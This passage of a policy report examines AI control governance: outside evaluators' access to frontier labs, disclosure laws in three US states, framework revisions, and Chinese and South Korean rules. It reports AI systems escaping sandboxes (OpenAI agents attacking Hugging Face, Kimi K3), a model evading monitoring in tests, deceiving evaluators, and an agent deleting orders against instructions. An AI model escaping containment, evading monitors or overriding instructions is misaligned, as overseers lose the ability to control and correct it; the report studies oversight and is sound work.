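| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
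| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | A report on released models only. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information |

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

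Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests the company refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction for loss of control, because those models may be the most capable. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its evaluators, it can report this to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full version of its report, but must leave it out of the public version.

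Conversations with employees are also contentious. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

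In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access", and Mowshowitz argues that the November programme does not fulfil that promise. He still welcomes it because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

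Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common for security flaws, where early publication could help an attacker. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's risk assessment is wrong, since a model might go on sale before the finding is published.

### Whether the assessors are independent

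Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology report. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

An evaluator that refuses money can still be dependent in other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from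 an audit.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the examiners' daily work better than their legal position, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic agreed to METR's access voluntarily. Gyges's criticism is therefore a convincing argument against treating METR as a substitute for a regulator. It is less convincing as a claim that the access achieves nothing, because METR has already published a disagreement with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold.

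Redactions limit what outsiders can do with such findings. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

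When experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence shows, anyone who wants to rely on the conclusion needs either the evidence itself or a second group of experts who have seen it. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that nobody else can examine. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the unredacted evidence, which would protect trade secrets without leaving the company and one evaluator as the only judges.

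In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Accenture makes money helping companies deploy AI, so its independence will need as much scrutiny as METR's.

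### Proof as a condition of building or selling

Under these arrangements, a developer can keep building while outsiders examine the evidence. The most demanding proposals would require the examination to come first. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

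Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The argument for requiring proof of control before release is that some failures cannot be corrected afterwards. Unlike a faulty car, a faulty AI system may be impossible to recall because people may have lost control of it. Medicines law already requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. At present, an AI developer can release a model while researchers still disagree about the evidence. A rule like the one for medicines would make the developer wait until they agreed, which would give it a strong reason to fund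 better methods of showing control.

Critics reply that the condition may be impossible to meet. No number of successful tests can prove that the failure rate is zero, and models may recognise when they are being tested. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Stix and colleagues add that solving alignment would not be enough, because ordinary malfunctions might still occur and are hard to rule out in advance. Requiring proof could then amount to a permanent ban.

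Supporters can answer that the statement calls for scientific consensus, a lower standard than mathematical proof. Regulators approve aircraft and drugs without proof that they will never fail. If no method can yet support a consensus on superintelligence, that is arguably a reason to wait. But regulators can draw on extensive engineering knowledge of how aircraft fail and on agreed designs for drug trials. A law that made consensus a condition would have to specify whose agreement counts and what happens if a few experts never agree.

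Some of the evidence could concern a system's environment rather than its inclinations. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where a system works, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do, and giving it only the permissions it needs. The wholesaler could show quite convincingly, without knowing anything about the model's goals, that its database rejects every deletion command from the agent. This approach works best when one company runs one agent. The provider of the underlying model cannot inspect the permissions that thousands of customers grant. A very capable system might also persuade people to grant it more permissions.

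Another objection is that the definitions could cover existing systems. *Reason*, an American libertarian magazine, made this argument against the Sanders–Casar bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Any ban based on traits carries this risk, because a trait such as acting without supervision is a matter of degree, and even an agent that tidies a database overnight has it to some extent. Drafters could define the trait more narrowly or combine it with a measure of capability. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would not cover the database agent, but lawmakers would still have to decide where to draw the line in research that AI already speeds up by a factor of about two at one company.

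Some supporters might accept that a rule covers existing systems. If a company sells agents it cannot reliably stop, it is not much of a defence that they are already on the market. But this argument supports requiring the company to fix the stop function, which is a much smaller demand than a ban on building the next model.

Another objection is that if American companies had to wait for proof while rivals ignored the condition, the most capable systems might come from places with weaker safeguards. A condition on sales would partly address this because, like the AI Act, it could apply to foreign suppliers. It would not cover a model that a foreign company or government builds for its own use. Supporters also argue that rivals have their own reasons to agree to limits, because an uncontrollable system would endanger the country that built it. This would motivate rivals only to the extent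 that they believe in the danger.

An agreement would also need a way to verify compliance. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. According to IT之家, Altman and Elon Musk both supported the proposal. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. An evaluator inside a company could check a claim like that against training records fairly easily, but would need methods that do not yet exist to confirm that a new model is controllable.

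## Publishing safety plans and risk reports

Even without such methods, California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish how they manage the risk of losing control. Signatories of the EU's Code also publish summaries of what they send to the AI Office. In both cases, companies can then be held to what they have published.

### What developers must publish, and when

In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" (the Legislature did not define "material"), it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

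A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer need only include seven basic items: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These items provide little information about control. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

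New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts, so officials know whom to question, but it includes no information about the model. The office can also make rules, and may consider requiring developers to publish more.

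Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Besides the duties it shares with California, the law requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other states requires, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In the May 2026 text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028.

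In the EU, officials receive the fullest documents. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. According to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), they must also explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework. The AI Act separately requires providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). This documentation is for officials and companies that build on the model.

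| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025 for the underlying duties |
| Framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public |
| Changes to the framework | New text and justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Update to the AI Office within five business days |
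| Report on a new model | Public by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Full report to the AI Office, summary to the public |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No separate summary |
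| Audit report | None | None | Redacted copy published yearly | None |

### What stays confidential

The internal-use summaries may be a state's only way to learn about a model that nobody outside the company uses. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, so a company will have little to send if it has barely assessed the risk. Its framework must still describe how it assesses the risk, which narrows this gap. Within California's Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries it receives with other government bodies.

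The laws do not specify what a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For an internal coding agent, a company might disclose what the agent can do unaided, how many staff use it, which of its actions a monitoring program checks, and who can order it to stop. An official who learned only that the risk was "low" could not tell whether the company had looked at any of this.

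Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The San Francisco Public Press reported that California's law gives the state no authority to review the redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to unredacted plans. The attorney general could presumably demand the original in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. In Illinois, the May text allows the auditor to read the unredacted version.

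### False statements and whistleblowers

All three states forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule could cover a blog post or an interview, because it applies to statements outside the required documents.

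Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model announces that the model evaded monitoring in only 4% of tests. This is true of its stronger monitoring program, but the figure for its standard program was 24%. If its staff mostly use the model under the standard program, the statement could be misleading without being false. The laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the state would have to find out what the company knew, and the evidence might have to come from an employee.

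California protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that it has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

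Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except for anyone accused in a report.

The protection is narrow. The legislature removed contractors from it before passing the bill, although a contractor may run the tests. A product engineer who sees a stop command fail would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. Illinois's May text largely copies California's and adds the state's emergency agency to the bodies employees can approach, but omits the rule on the burden of proof. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

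### When a published promise becomes a duty

California's law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company violates its framework, even if nobody is harmed. For example, a company that commits to a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it. A disclosure law can therefore have much the same effect as a capability rule if the company makes a precise promise.

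The difficulty is that the company chooses the words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. Its list of security measures includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is outgoing network traffic, so the sentence is about whether a running model can reach the internet.

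| Words | Could the state enforce them? |
|---|---|
| "Model execution" | Probably. The sentence names no exceptions, though OpenAI could argue about which models the framework covers |
| "is sandboxed" | Yes. An investigator can check whether a model ran in an isolated environment |
| "restricted egress" | Only in a clear case. Unlimited internet access would break the promise, but a few permitted connections would not |
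| "by default" | Hardly. OpenAI can make exceptions, and the sentence sets no conditions for them |

The framework was already public when OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. The escape did not obviously breach this sentence, because OpenAI promised to use a sandbox and a flawed sandbox still counts as one. The state would have a better case if it found that staff had run the models without a sandbox.

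OpenAI also limits its framework's processes for assessing and mitigating risk to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. California's requirement covers internal use in general, so the state could argue that the framework is too narrow to comply. It would then be alleging that the framework omits required content, not that OpenAI failed to follow it.

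OpenAI could have written that no model may connect to an outside address unless the head of security has approved it in writing. An investigator could then compare the network logs with the approvals. But a company that promised this could break the law by forgetting one approval, while a competitor with vaguer wording would be safe. Making promises binding therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. New York requires detail, which may counteract this a little if the state's new office enforces the requirement.

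Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document. When OpenAI (2026) announced its new framework on 28 May, it said its older Preparedness Framework still guided its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that broke a promise made only in the voluntary document might avoid the penalty for breaching its legal framework, but the rule against misleading statements could still apply if the company had said it was keeping the promise.

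### Whether disclosure is enough

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach and became the basis for California's law. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report, told the news site CalMatters that the law would bring much-needed disclosure. He belongs to a Stanford group that scores AI companies on transparency, and the companies' average score had fallen over the previous year. This suggests that voluntary disclosure was not enough.

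Supporters also hope that disclosure will show lawmakers what to regulate. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, calls it "evidence-generating policy" because nobody yet knows what all the harms will be. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a possible blueprint for such measures elsewhere. Lawmakers could, for example, compare several companies' published thresholds before setting one of their own.

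Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it was better to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today" than "reactively tomorrow". The endorsement was a fairly small commitment for the company, which already published a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Writing existing practice into law still has some value, because a company can then no longer stop publishing when competition increases.

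Critics object that the law sets no minimum standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) acknowledges that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", and that demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance are needed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would set minimum standards for frameworks.

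California also left out much of the verification that the experts had recommended. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators deleted this requirement shortly before passing the bill. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. She was not accusing any company of breaking the law, but her remark is awkward for supporters of disclosure because the law had been in force for seven months and her committee had examined the bill. Bommasani had warned before the law took effect that a great deal would depend on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

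### How developers report changes to their frameworks

Zhu's September 2026 study provides some independent evidence. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

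Developers had published an account for eight of the revisions, which together made 392 material changes. They identified 140 of these changes, including their direction. For another 134, they named only the commitment or its general type, and they did not mention the remaining 118. By the stricter measure, 64% of the changes were not properly disclosed.

Most revisions also weakened the frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers failed to properly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an illustration of a threshold for AI research. It later dropped the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without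 a number, outsiders will find it harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

None of this necessarily breaks the law, because California requires developers to justify their changes but not to list them. If a developer raised its critical level for evading monitoring from 30% to 40% and explained that it had "updated thresholds in light of experience", it would probably comply. Developers did not properly disclose 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign that it helped.

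The study's most direct evidence on compliance concerns xAI. Zhu found no account of any kind for four of the company's revisions, including one from June 2026 that made 44 material changes. California's 30-day rule was in force by then, but whether xAI broke it depends on whether the revised document is the company's framework under California law and whether the changes amount to a "material modification", which the law does not define.

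The percentages are less certain than they look because language models did much of the coding and nobody except Zhu checked it. Other models that coded a sample often differed from Zhu on whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, though they also classified most changes as weakening commitments. Counting changes by section of the document, instead of by commitment, lowers the 64% to 49%.

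Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing the old and new text would be enough. It takes almost no effort to produce and would show that 30% had become 40%, though readers would still have to spot the change among the minor edits. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, where it failed to properly identify 58 of 86 material changes. The AI Office could also make the comparison itself, since it receives every update from signatories.

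## Meeting control duties in China, South Korea and Japan

Chinese regulators also receive documents that the public never sees, many of them before a chatbot is released. South Korea's science ministry collects safety results from developers of the largest AI systems. Japan's AI law requires no filing and asks companies to cooperate. A company selling an agent in all three countries has to separate binding rules from guidance, which is hardest in China because official texts use the word "controllable" in several senses.

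### What "controllable" means in China

China's National Security Law of 2015 requires core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be secure and controllable (*kekong*, 可控). The law is binding, but it concerns the state's control over technology the country depends on and does not address whether an operator can stop a machine.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry gave "controllable" a more technical meaning. Under the committee's ethical norms, people should be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or suspend it, at any time. The norms carry no penalties. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2025) calls the 2017 phrase a well-known slogan and interprets its use in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about losing control of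 AI.

The older meaning remains in use. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) finds that a government policy of May 2026 strongly emphasises "indigenous controllability" and promotes domestic operating systems and open-source chips. About two weeks earlier, Chinese authorities had blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Blocking the takeover did not make the company's agents easier to stop.

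Control over information is a separate matter. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and stop unlawful content. A provider could comply by filtering its chatbot's answers, even if an agent running on the same model ignored stop commands. To tell which kind of control a Chinese rule covers, it helps to ask whether a failed command, a forbidden answer or dependence on a foreign supplier would breach it.

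### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The technical meaning of control is clearest in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China has issued in three versions under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two. The 2024 version did not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

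*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that version 2.0 also calls for more consensus on jointly tackling loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see a related standards plan as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

These scenarios are far more extreme than the failed stop in Rotterdam. Version 3.0, issued on 14 September 2026, pays more attention to agents that can already act in the world. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. A company therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the framework, but it may have to explain the departure to an official.

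Commentary on the framework also combines political and technical aims. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the goal of version 2.0 as keeping technology under human control, and said the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An operator's ability to halt an agent could serve all of these aims, but censoring a chatbot's answers would do little for humanity's long-term survival.

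Many Chinese experts doubt the catastrophic scenarios. According to Geopolitechs, they object that these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and shutdown mechanisms. The Rotterdam case partly supports them, since revoking the agent's passwords ended the deletions. But limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a software flaw, and in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reported. The experts' argument is a good reason to build hard limits, but those limits still need to be tested.

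### Binding rules and guidance in China

| Instrument | Status | Relevance to control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Binding | Users can switch off recommendations |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Assessment and filing for certain public services; a duty to stop unlawful content |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Deadlines measured in hours |
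| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025, in force 2026) | Binding | General security duties; the AI article mainly directs the state |
| Opinions on agents (May 2026) | Government policy | Limits on an agent's authority; the user decides |
| Security guidelines for deploying agents (July 2026) | Guidance | Advice for organisations that use agents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Risks from agents and robots |
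| Self-discipline convention on agents (November 2026) | Voluntary | Companies' own commitments |

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that legislators added an article on AI after some members of the legislature's standing committee, local governments and the public asked for one. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives companies no new duty to make AI controllable. The rest of the amendment affects companies more because it raises the fines for breaching general cybersecurity duties, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. The fines can now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases.

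China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms come closer to requiring a stop function. Providers must give users a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendations and stop the service immediately when a user does so. In the terms used earlier, this is a capability rule. It lets people control what an app shows them, but it would not help an engineer stop an AI agent that was deleting orders.

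In China, filing is the main checkpoint before release. Under Article 17 of the 2023 measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing rules allow ten working days after a service starts, but in practice the regulator reviews a large model before the public can use it. A company that builds on a model already on the regulator's list usually has a simpler process and registers its application with the provincial office.

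The assessment mostly measures the content of a model's answers. The method, which the standards committee TC260 set out in 2024, later became the basis for a national standard. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These thresholds don't measure whether the model obeys a stop command.

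The 2023 measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face would fall outside the filing rules, however much computation the model had used. The exclusion is easier to apply than the EU's research exemptions because it depends on who can use the service, but both leave such tests uncovered. General cybersecurity and criminal law would still apply.

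A narrower rule in Chinese data protection law covers automated decisions that have a major effect on someone's rights or interests. That person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made solely by automated means. If an agent rejects an applicant in Shanghai, the applicant could use these rights, but they apply only to that decision and do not let the applicant halt the agent.

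Ethics review may bring the technical meaning of *kekong* closer to a binding duty. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules that listed "controllable and trustworthy" among the points for a review committee to examine. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, counts AI ethics among three areas of new regulation that year. A review committee can question a project before it goes ahead, but if the rules mention controllability only in general terms, the committee has to decide what evidence is enough.

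### Reporting deadlines in China

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The Chinese duty concerned illegal content. The 2023 measures require a provider to stop such content, correct the model and report to the authorities, but they set no deadline in hours. They also require a channel for user complaints.

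General cybersecurity rules in force since 1 November 2025 set shorter deadlines. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have four. They must send a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The definition of an incident includes software and hardware faults, so an attacker need not be involved.

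If the wholesaler's agent had deleted the orders in Shanghai, the company would have had to work out whether the incident was serious enough. One trigger is a direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan, and another is a leak of personal information about more than a million people. At eight yuan to the euro, the loss of €300,000 comes to

300,000 × 8 = 2.4 million yuan,

which is less than half the financial trigger. If the loss had been three times as large, the report would have been due by about six in the morning, long before staff had finished restoring the records. The company would have to send what it knew and add the rest later.

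TC260 has also issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which AI Safety in China (2025) covers alongside the amended Cybersecurity Law. The guide can help a company prepare, but the cybersecurity rules set the binding deadlines.

### China's 2026 rules on agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents. The Opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs, distinguish decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent can make alone. Users should keep the right to know and "the ultimate decision-making authority", and agents should not exceed what users have authorised. The wholesaler's first agent would not have met these requirements, because it could delete orders against instructions.

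It is less clear how far the Opinions bind developers. The Straits Times describes them as requiring developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The corresponding passage in the translation is an instruction to develop tools for this purpose, and the Opinions include no penalty for developers that fail to do so. They are better read as a policy that sets out what officials should include in later rules.

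For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate, and to use filing, testing and recalls in line with existing laws. For lower-risk uses such as office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. A database agent at a wholesaler would probably count as office work, while an agent that approves loans or medical treatment could face much stricter checks.

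Standards bodies have begun to supply technical detail. China's first national standard on connecting agents gives them digital identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). An engineer like the one in Rotterdam could find helper processes more easily if each had its own identity. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agent security that identifies 11 threats. Its proposed measures include limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms" (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). In July the committee then issued guidelines for organisations that deploy agents (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *China*).

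Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary convention on agents in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight measures include trust mechanisms, security and internal governance, but also faster deployment in industry. Although the convention is voluntary, companies may feel pressure to comply because a state research institute led the group.

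On 15 July 2026, binding rules took effect in China for services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba chose to disable custom agents in their apps in response. *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) adds that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, which led to protests from users who lost their chat histories. The rules exclude workplace assistants and customer service bots, so they would not apply to the recruitment agent.

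Courts could give the softer documents some legal force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI software. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers. A claimant might therefore cite the Opinions, which carry no penalty of their own, to show what a careful provider would have done.

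There is little record of enforcement of control duties. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, describes sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and sector-specific rules. These cases show that the regulator enforces AI rules, but not how it would treat a failure to stop an AI system.

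China may introduce more binding law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises plans announced in November for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and for safety standards covering a system's whole life. Officials had not given a text or a start date. Standards that apply from development onwards could close the gap for models used only inside the company, if they become mandatory.

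### South Korea: one threshold for compute, another for impact

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers very large systems, and the government's decree sets the compute threshold at a total of 10^26 operations, the same as California's. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

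The 400-billion-parameter model, at 1.06 × 10^26 operations, would meet the test's compute condition, and its developer would then have to check the other conditions. No South Korean model met the full test when the law took effect, so the duty was mainly preparation for later models.

An operator of a qualifying system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also arrange to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an individual AI incident, so a company could comply with it without immediately telling the ministry that a stop command had failed.

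Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI of any size. AI is high-impact if it is used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, loan decisions or hiring, and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Under Article 34, operators must have a risk management plan, explain the AI's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people manage and supervise the system, and keep records of these measures. Companies must check whether their AI is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm.

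The wording on supervision is much shorter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and does not mention a stop button or a safe state. The ministry has also treated a person's involvement in the final decision as a reason a system may not be high-impact. This makes some sense, because a program that only advises a recruiter has less power over applicants. But it could let a company avoid the duty of effective oversight by pointing to a recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it.

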